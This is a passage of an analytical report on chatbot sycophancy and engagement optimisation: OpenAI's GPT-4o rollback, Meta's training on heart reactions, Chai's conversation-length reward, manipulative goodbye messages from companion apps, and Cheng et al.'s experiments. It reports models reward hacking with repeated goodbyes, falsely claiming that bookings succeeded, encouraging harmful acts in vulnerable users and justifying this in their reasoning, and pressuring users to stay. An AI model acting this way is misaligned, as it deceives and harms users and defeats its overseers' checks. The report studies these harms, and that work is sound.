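The two explanations also describe the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data a little differently. In the first, OpenAI presents this feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models. In the second, it says the update added a reward signal based on the feedback. Both can be accurate if the company had previously used the feedback in some other way, for instance to select training examples. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the second post to mean that OpenAI had never added such a reward before.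 He considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI defends the signal on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is a good reason to collect complaints but a weaker one for rewarding praise.

### Why the checks did not stop it

The results of OpenAI's automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.

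None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as models mirroring their users and users coming to rely on them emotionally, but had not made this research part of its release process. Tests for sycophancy did exist, such as Anthropic's from 2022.

OpenAI asks experienced staff to spend time with each new version of a model, an exercise it calls a "vibe check". Some who tried this update said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI says that sycophancy was not an explicit part of this testing, although the company had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong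 call".

The A/B test was a particularly weak safeguard because it counted users' thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to flatter would probably do well on it. The expert testers' impressions were the only evidence in the process that did not depend on users' approval or on tests built for other problems.

OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and consider letting volunteers try some updates early. In its first post, it had promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help with people who enjoy flattery for a day and then tire of it, but would do less for someone attached to a chatbot that always takes their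 side, because that person may stay satisfied for months.

### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some of the employees they interviewed spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

According to their report, engineers had built many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them down to the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss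 the problem, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

The evidence for these claims varies in strength:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs clicks, and launched despite some testers' doubts | OpenAI's own published account |
| OpenAI tracks whether people return to ChatGPT | On-record statement by a spokesperson; OpenAI also lists "usage patterns" among its A/B measures |
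| Users were more likely to return daily to HH | Four unnamed employees |
| The Model Behavior team thought HH felt off | One unnamed member of the team; OpenAI's account of its testers broadly agrees |
| The team opened a Slack channel about sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |
| Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked | The Times, without naming a source; OpenAI's account broadly agrees |

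The Slack channel matters most for any claim about what OpenAI knew, and the two accounts are hardest to reconcile on this point. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but the employees describe a discussion of it in the channel. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing or never reached the people who approved the launch. Dated messages would settle the question, and plaintiffs can ask for them in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

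### Return visits, time spent and revenue

The employees' account of HH seems to conflict with OpenAI's statements that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company wants to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it also watches whether they return because that shows they find ChatGPT useful.

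Return visits and time spent are different measures, so both accounts can be true. Someone who asks for a dinner recipe every evening returns daily but uses ChatGPT for perhaps two minutes at a time, while a single nine-hour conversation each month adds far more time and hardly affects the daily return rate. A company could ignore session length and still choose whichever version brings more people back. That is also engagement optimisation, so a denial about time spent, even if accurate, does not rule it out.

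Whether OpenAI was optimising for return visits in April 2025 depends on how it used the return rate. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT that year, said that the company had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected because they cared about impressive research and saw no reason to count users. By April 2025, according to the Times, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. HH did well on return visits, but users also preferred its answers. No public evidence shows which result carried more weight in the decision, or that return visits were ever part of the reward used in training.

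Wong's interpretation of return visits is also open to question. The figures don't distinguish a person who comes back because yesterday's answer was correct from one who comes back because they have nobody else to talk to. To tell them apart, a company would need to look at what people were saying, or ask them why they came back.

The Times reported that OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, had 800 million weekly users and needed billions of dollars from investors. Its success depends partly on steadily increasing the number of people who use ChatGPT and pay for it. A subscriber pays the same flat monthly fee whether a conversation lasts three minutes or three hours, and the longer conversation costs more to run. OpenAI therefore has less to gain from long sessions than from people who keep coming back and renew. This makes its denial about time spent more believable, but it also gives it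 a motive to prefer a version like HH.

### GPT-5 and the demand for GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI's own tests found the new model less sycophantic. Outside tests mostly examined how it responded to people in distress. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, worked with a team of Stanford psychiatrists to compare the two models. It found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice more specific to the user's condition. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said the model could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, though GPT-5 still faltered when users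 described feeling addicted to chatbots.

OpenAI has separately measured how well its models comply with the Model Spec as a whole. GPT-4o and the faster version of GPT-5 did clearly worse than the models of their generation that reason before answering, while later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. OpenAI acknowledges that it would expect newer models to score somewhat higher, because it has changed the Spec since it trained the older ones. The overall score also covers many rules unrelated to flattery.

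Some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and felt as if they had lost a friend. Many wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI made it available again. Users did not always cite praise as their reason for liking GPT-4o. A Reddit user who described themselves as a mental wellness practitioner valued the way it told people that seeking support had taken courage. Such warmth need not be sycophantic, so users who wanted GPT-4o back did not necessarily want flattery. Their reaction did mean, however, that OpenAI could lose goodwill by making its chatbot less agreeable.

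By mid-October Altman was ready to loosen the restrictions. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers could now choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". That month Turley also declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. They told Hill and Valentino-DeVries he had said that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a target of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. If their account is right, OpenAI was still setting goals for daily use six months after the rollback, and its managers thought the safer model was hurting that measure. The target is again consistent with the denial about time spent, because daily active users is a count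 of people.

OpenAI told developers in late 2025 that their access to the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o would end on 16 February 2026, according to coverage collected in Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. It had not yet announced a date for removing the model from ChatGPT itself, but has since removed it.

### What the Model Spec says now

Before the April update, OpenAI had already expanded its Model Spec with the aim of making ChatGPT less sycophantic, as The Decoder reported at the time in *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the update went against this specification. OpenAI had no release test to check whether its models followed it.

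OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times. According to the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added detail on appropriate relationships between chatbots and teenagers. A larger revision, published on 29 October and announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

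Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new Spec tells the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the situations they did not anticipate, where they most need its help. The model should therefore consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. The Spec's example is a user who wants to send an angry email and might later regret it. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision.

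Of the Model Spec's five core values, human agency is the closest to the problem of dependence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that encouraged someone to bring it every decision would fall short of this. The Spec also has a new section on how a model should use past conversations and memories, one of the factors OpenAI suspected of contributing to the April 2025 update's sycophancy.

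These rules conflict when a user wants only validation, because the model should not flatter but should also respect what the user wants and avoid paternalism. It is unclear, for example, how hard the model should press someone who has stopped seeing their friends and says they are happier for it. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases like this. Constantin notes that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A court could treat the Spec as evidence of what OpenAI intended, but would need test results or transcripts to know how a given model behaved.

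### What OpenAI intended

Many of the Reddit users quoted or described in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) believed that OpenAI had made its chatbot agreeable to keep users engaged and attract subscribers. One compared it to the features that keep people on social networks. Others blamed RLHF, the training data or users themselves. The researchers collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025.

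The study is evidence of what people without inside knowledge of OpenAI believe. It doesn't give the share who held the business theory, and the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they would have picked up people with strong feelings about it. Users' memories can also be unreliable. One recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as agreeable, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account.

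OpenAI almost certainly did not set out to make ChatGPT flatter people. It had a rule against sycophancy, and it withdrew the update quickly when users complained. But it did want people to like the model and come back, and flattery turned out to be one way to achieve that.

It is less clear whether OpenAI foresaw the flattery and accepted it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and some testers had misgivings, but this does not show that it knew this version was sycophantic. If the people who approved HH had read the Slack discussion that the three employees describe, they foresaw at least some of the flattery. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back had carried risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her warning grew out of an internal debate that began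 in 2020 about Replika, a companion app (a chatbot sold as a friend or partner) that ran on OpenAI's technology. Her account is evidence that staff understood the general danger years earlier, but not of what anyone knew about HH.

There is a stronger case that OpenAI knowingly accepted sycophancy as a side effect in the version it restored. After the rollback, ChatGPT ran on an update from late March, known inside the company as GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The company described the restored model as more balanced, which may well have been true compared with HH, but hundreds of millions of people continued to use a model whose sycophancy Altman had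 acknowledged.

OpenAI could have known that the chatbot was annoying without knowing that it was dangerous. In March, Altman and other leaders received a series of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this alerted the company to the new behaviour. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI connected sycophancy with risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. But at the time of these updates it was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it had individual reports but did not know how common such cases were. A plaintiff seeking punitive damages would need evidence that someone with authority had connected GG's flattery with a danger to users and kept the model running anyway.

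## Meta's training on heart reactions and companion apps' goodbye messages

Much of the evidence about OpenAI's interest in return visits comes from unnamed employees. By contrast, researchers at Meta and at Chai, which makes a companion app, have published papers on how they trained or selected chatbot replies to raise measures of use. The papers document this aim, but the effect on users is less clear. In companion apps' goodbye messages, the pressure on users is easy to see, but the messages do not show whether anyone at the company intended it.

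### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to attach a heart to it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used these hearts to train a language model. The team objected to ordinary preference training because hired raters follow researchers' guidelines and may not want what the product's users want.

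The team compared hearts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks by checking how well each predicted that a new user would still be active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The team controlled for how many prompts the person had sent on the first day and how often they had generated images.

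The association is modest. If half of new users normally came back, 8% higher odds would bring the share to about 52%. A rise of ten percentage points is also very large when users give a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. People who already like the chatbot may also give hearts and return without the hearts affecting whether they return. The team treated return visits as a sign of satisfaction and hearts as a practical stand-in for it. Training on hearts is still engagement optimisation, because it aims to raise positive reactions.

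The researchers built the reward model, P[Love], from a million replies in real conversations, each labelled by whether it had received a heart. They over-represented replies with hearts so that these made up 10% of the examples. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of Meta's chat model also had a correlation of 0.95 with how many hearts those versions had received in live tests. Han and colleagues therefore suggested using it to screen new versions before release, alongside checks on accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

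They also found that users tended to give hearts to encouraging replies, pleasant endings, and factual answers that seemed correct. The reward model learned to favour encouragement and pleasant endings but was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals, and filtering the data barely helped. Such a reward model could easily favour sycophancy, since it would penalise a cheerful reply little or not at all for endorsing a mistake. One high-scoring reply did challenge the user, though, telling them in very affectionate language that they could choose a different path from the "thug life".

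### The live test at Meta

The researchers trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on heart reactions, which they set at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Violations in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
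|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 (up 9.7%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 (up 28%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The evidence for the 28% rise is strong, though the rise amounts to 280 extra hearts per million replies. The evidence for the 9.7% rise is weaker. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person may have sent many of them.

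Helpfulness and safety both declined in Han and colleagues' results, although their introduction says that hearts rose "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". They put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary, but the Bradley-Terry formula can convert the score gaps into preference rates. A rater would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's, which scored 0.25 points lower, about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions.

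Replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The aggressive version also learned to exploit the reward, a failure known as reward hacking. Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with return visits, but messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one, because people often give a heart as they leave. The model began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" and said goodbye at every turn to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In another example, a user says hello and the chatbot replies that it was nice chatting.

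The study did not measure sycophancy, since none of its tests checked whether the models endorsed a false belief or a bad decision. The published results of the live test cover hearts but not return visits, so they do not show that the training brought anyone back. Han and colleagues considered the moderate version a healthy balance, but they do not say that Meta released either heart-trained version after the test.

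Meta did release other models that it had trained for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper says these models were "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Meta launched the first public version in July 2024, and seven of the eight versions it deployed from then on beat the baseline in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in what the paper calls engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth.

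Nie and colleagues were clearly trying to increase engagement. Their main reward came from trained raters, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. They also built models to predict what users would do next. They tried predicting heart reactions, but kept only the predictions of whether a user would write again within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They used both to help select examples for further training. The rise in engagement may not have come from flattery, because the characters also became much better at following their instructions (from 59.2% to 84.8%), and users may prefer characters that stay in role.

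### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2%

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study how far a model might go to win approval from someone in trouble. Meta's test could not show this, and an experiment on real users could hurt them. The researchers began with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied feedback in place of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

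In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them and sometimes explained how to do it. In another, it learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. Both are forms of sycophancy, but the training also produced deception. When a booking tool failed and users could not see the error, they tended to give an honest report a thumbs-down. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the last setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting was unrealistic, because simulated users who made the harmful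 choice then had a good experience.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with as few as 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to answer the rest properly. It distinguished the two groups by their background descriptions, which suggested that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It still targeted these users when the researchers removed the explicit statement that they were gullible.

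Ordinary testing could easily miss such behaviour. If a chatbot gives harmful replies to 2% of users, a random sample of 100 users has about a 13% chance of including none of them, and the average approval score would still look excellent. Hired raters pose less of this risk because a model usually knows nothing about them and cannot adapt to their individual weaknesses, whereas users reveal a great deal about themselves as they talk.

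The safeguards the researchers tested were mostly disappointing. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which could falsely reassure a developer. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to catch. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no change, and they detected none when 2% of users were vulnerable. The models' written reasoning was no better a guide, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's good. A lawyer who obtained such records might read them as signs of concern for the user.

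These results depend on how the researchers told the simulated users to behave. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and attempts to train on conversations of up to ten exchanges were unstable. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce if some users reward harmful replies, but it does not measure how many real users do so. The same pattern appeared in larger models from another family, so it was not limited to one small Llama model.

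Later evidence from real products is incomplete. OpenAI's reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to flattery in April 2025, though nobody has reported that it singled out vulnerable people. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited companion apps and found signs that replies to people in distress varied with users' existing psychological risks and their bond with the companion. Shallow tests of behaviour did not detect these differences. The comparison was exploratory, and the differences are not necessarily bad, since a chatbot ought to respond differently to someone at risk. Still, the finding supports the warning that an average can conceal how a chatbot treats particular users.

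### How Chai trained for longer conversations

Companion apps have a more obvious reason than general assistants to prolong conversation, because conversation is their product. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of five such apps' interfaces, notes that Replika gained half a million downloads in April 2020, early in the pandemic. Users of these apps can control features such as a companion's appearance. Meta's characters can also generate images during a chat, which Nie and colleagues say adds significantly to engagement. To improve first impressions, they drew at least 10% of their selected training data from the openings of conversations.

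Chai went further and trained on the length of the conversation itself. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, call engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot. In the simplest version of their method, they gave each past reply a label:

label = 1 if the user wrote again after the reply, and 0 if the conversation ended there

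The team trained a reward model to predict the label from the conversation so far, and the app used it to pick the best of several draft replies. The team also tried labels based on star ratings and on whether users regenerated a reply. In A/B tests, the method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of new users who came back, by more than 30%.

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often. That is reasonable for entertainment, but users who keep talking because they are interested get the same label as users who are reluctant to be rude. Suppose a user writes that it is time for bed. If the chatbot wishes them goodnight and they leave, its reply gets a 0. If it hints at a secret and they ask what it is, the reply gets a 1. With enough such examples, the reward model would learn to score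 the hint higher, even if nobody at the company wrote a rule about goodbyes.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied how users end conversations with companion apps. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), they found that between 11% and 20% of users explicitly said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data, and that on some apps more than half did so after longer conversations. De Freitas pointed out that a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and that a company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to exploit that signal.

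The researchers opened new conversations on six apps, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said they were leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply used emotional pressure. The share that did was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. None of the replies from Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, used it.

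The usually cited average of 37% manipulative replies excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* gave 43%, which came from an earlier draft. The rate also depends on how strictly manipulation is defined, since the most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which friends often say to each other.

In two later experiments, the researchers tested five of the tactics on American adults. The table combines the results of those experiments with those of the audit. Some replies used more than one tactic.

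| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 13.4% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Suggesting that it is too soon to leave | 34.2% | 0.98 | 48 |
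| Claiming to need the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |

### Why people stayed and what it cost the apps

In the experiment on continued use, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. They then said goodbye, received a randomly assigned reply, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a neutral reply and 98 seconds after Jessie said it wanted to tell them one more thing. Harvard Gazette reports that pressure raised engagement by up to 14-fold, which is correct for the number of messages, but the neutral group sent only about one message for every four people.

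Many of those who kept writing were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of these conversations and found that 75% of the participants repeated that they were going, and 43% replied politely, some taking care not to hurt the chatbot's feelings. Participants who stayed did not report enjoying the chat more. Their ratings suggested that they responded out of curiosity and, when the chatbot's replies were pushier, out of anger, which produced short retorts rather than longer visits. Guilt did not explain the effect. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of chat, and it raised curiosity without changing enjoyment.

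This casts doubt on the assumption behind Chai's training, because a reward model that counts another message as success would fully reward a reply that only annoyed someone into answering. The findings on enjoyment are stronger than those on curiosity and anger as causes, because the findings on causes rely on participants' own ratings of their feelings afterwards.

The experiments measured about a minute of extra chat among paid participants, so they cannot show that such replies lead to heavy use over months. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This result counts against treating every companion app as inherently addictive, though the trial did not isolate the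 effect of particular tactics.

To measure the harm to the apps, the researchers showed 1,137 people a short exchange from a fictional app. Participants were much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it when it pretended to restrain the user or claimed to need them. Hinting that the user would miss something did the app no measurable harm, although participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this tactic and that regulators might need to define what is acceptable. A later summary, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceive an intention to manipulate. Competition may therefore discourage clinging replies but not hints about missing something,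 which are the most effective tactic.

Participants also rated how much the company deserved to be sued. The average was 17 out of 100 for the neutral reply and 37 for pretended restraint, while the hint made no difference. An extra minute of chat is hardly an injury, but a plaintiff with a serious injury could use a goodbye message as evidence of how an app was designed.

### Whether anyone wrote the goodbye messages

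De Freitas and his colleagues leave open whether the messages came from training, developers' instructions or an unplanned effect of fine-tuning, and whether the designers knew about them. Each explanation is plausible. A developer could instruct a companion to sound reluctant when the user leaves. Training on continued conversation could produce the same replies through the process described above. The replies could also come from fiction, where partings are often dramatic and a character might grab someone's arm at the door. Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned their chatbot on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it dull.

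The differences between apps suggest that companies have some control over the behaviour, and Flourish shows that a companion can just say goodbye. But the differences may also come from the characters tested. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a possessive character may try to stop the user from leaving because its description calls for it. If another user wrote that description, the company might try to claim Section 230 protection for part of the reply.

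Chai's result complicates the theory that training is responsible for the messages. Chai had published the most explicit method for prolonging conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of emotional pressure among the five apps that used it. The company may have changed its system between 2023 and the audit, or its training may have had little effect on goodbyes. Determining where the messages came from would require the instructions, training data and test results held by each company.

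The origin of the goodbye messages should matter little to a strict-liability claim in California, but a great deal to a claim for negligence or punitive damages. An instruction to make users feel guilty would be far more damaging to a company than a pattern the model had learned from novels.

### What the companies chose and foresaw

Han and colleagues at Meta report that they chose heart reactions as a training target because hearts were linked to return visits and tended to go to encouraging replies. They therefore foresaw a more positive tone, and arguably intended it. They describe the loss of helpfulness as predictable. The repeated goodbyes were an unwanted side effect that led them to limit the weight on hearts. For its AI characters, Meta chose engagement as the goal and kept deploying new versions that raised it.

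Chai's researchers were just as open about choosing conversation length and retention as targets. Their paper is good evidence that the company wanted people to talk for longer, but it gives no sign that anyone expected the chatbots to put emotional pressure on users at the end of a chat. The other audited apps' replies are not enough on their own to show that the companies set such a target or decided to have their apps reply this way.

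None of this amounts to knowledge of a danger to users. Williams and colleagues warned in 2024 that training on user feedback could lead a model to single out vulnerable people. Han and colleagues do not cite that study, although they discuss conflicts between users' preferences and safety. By September 2025, De Freitas was publicly cautioning app makers that some goodbye tactics could expose them to legal liability. He suggested that they reconsider these tactics, or at least use only some of them.

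## Studies of what agreeable chatbots do to their users

Plaintiffs need evidence that agreeable replies harm users, because a company can train a chatbot to please people without injuring anyone. Experiments show that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot leaves people more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to apologise. The evidence for the more serious harms alleged in the lawsuits, such as delusions, dependence and suicide, consists mostly of correlations and collections of cases, which cannot separate the chatbot's influence from problems users already had.

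### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the replies of 11 models with human judgments. The study appeared in *Science* in March. The researchers used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing possibly harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. For each model they calculated an endorsement rate:

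endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the user's action / replies that explicitly affirm it or explicitly do not

On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the user 51% of the time, although the forum had judged all of these users to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the harmful acts 47% of the time. On general advice, humans endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the paper reports a 48% higher rate for the models.

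Its headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, is easy to misread. It appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase. The models' rate on general advice would then be about 87%, more than double the human rate. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the study used only posts that the forum had condemned, so any disagreement with the forum counts as siding with the user.

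The rates also exclude replies that took no explicit side. For a typical model, they cover only 885 replies to the advice requests and 1,432 to the harmful statements. Cheng and colleagues report the same pattern when they classify the excluded replies in other ways.

Endorsement can be hard to spot in a reply. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

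The choice of human judges is open to dispute. *Science* later published a letter from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study, along with a reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*. In the reply, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. The study's judges were strangers with no stake in the conflict. A friend might be gentler or blunter, and Cheng and colleagues leave open which way this would move the result. Replacing the forum's verdicts with those of online crowdworkers did not change the result.

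Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using each model's own verdicts on an unnamed narrator as its baseline. In those verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found fault in 94% of the posts and a small Qwen model in only 58%, so comparing models with humans partly measures how strict each model is with everyone.

### What one conversation changes

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own, such as excluding someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour.

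| Experiment | People | Belief in being right, after the sycophantic reply | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Real conflict, in live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

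The effect was smallest for real conflicts, as one would expect, since participants already had a view of their own quarrels. Even then, their average belief that they were right was about 5.2 after the sycophantic chat and 4.2 after the critical one. For the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote messages to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often.

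Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the difference between the groups is a causal effect. It is harder to say how much of it comes from flattery. In their 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues say they told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Suppose a participant would have rated themselves 4.7 without any chat. If agreement raised that to 5.2 and condemnation lowered it to 4.2, only half of the gap would be due to sycophancy. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. A court would want to know what a safer design would have done, but the study compared the agreeable chatbot with one that condemned users, which nobody proposes as a safer design.

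The effect also held across age, gender, personality and familiarity with AI, which matters for the lawsuits because it weakens the argument that sycophancy influences only unusually fragile people. It was just as strong when the researchers told participants that the reply came from an AI, so reminding users that they are talking to a machine may do little. The experiment did not test a warning that the machine tends to agree with its users, which is closer to the warning that plaintiffs in a failure-to-warn case would say was missing.

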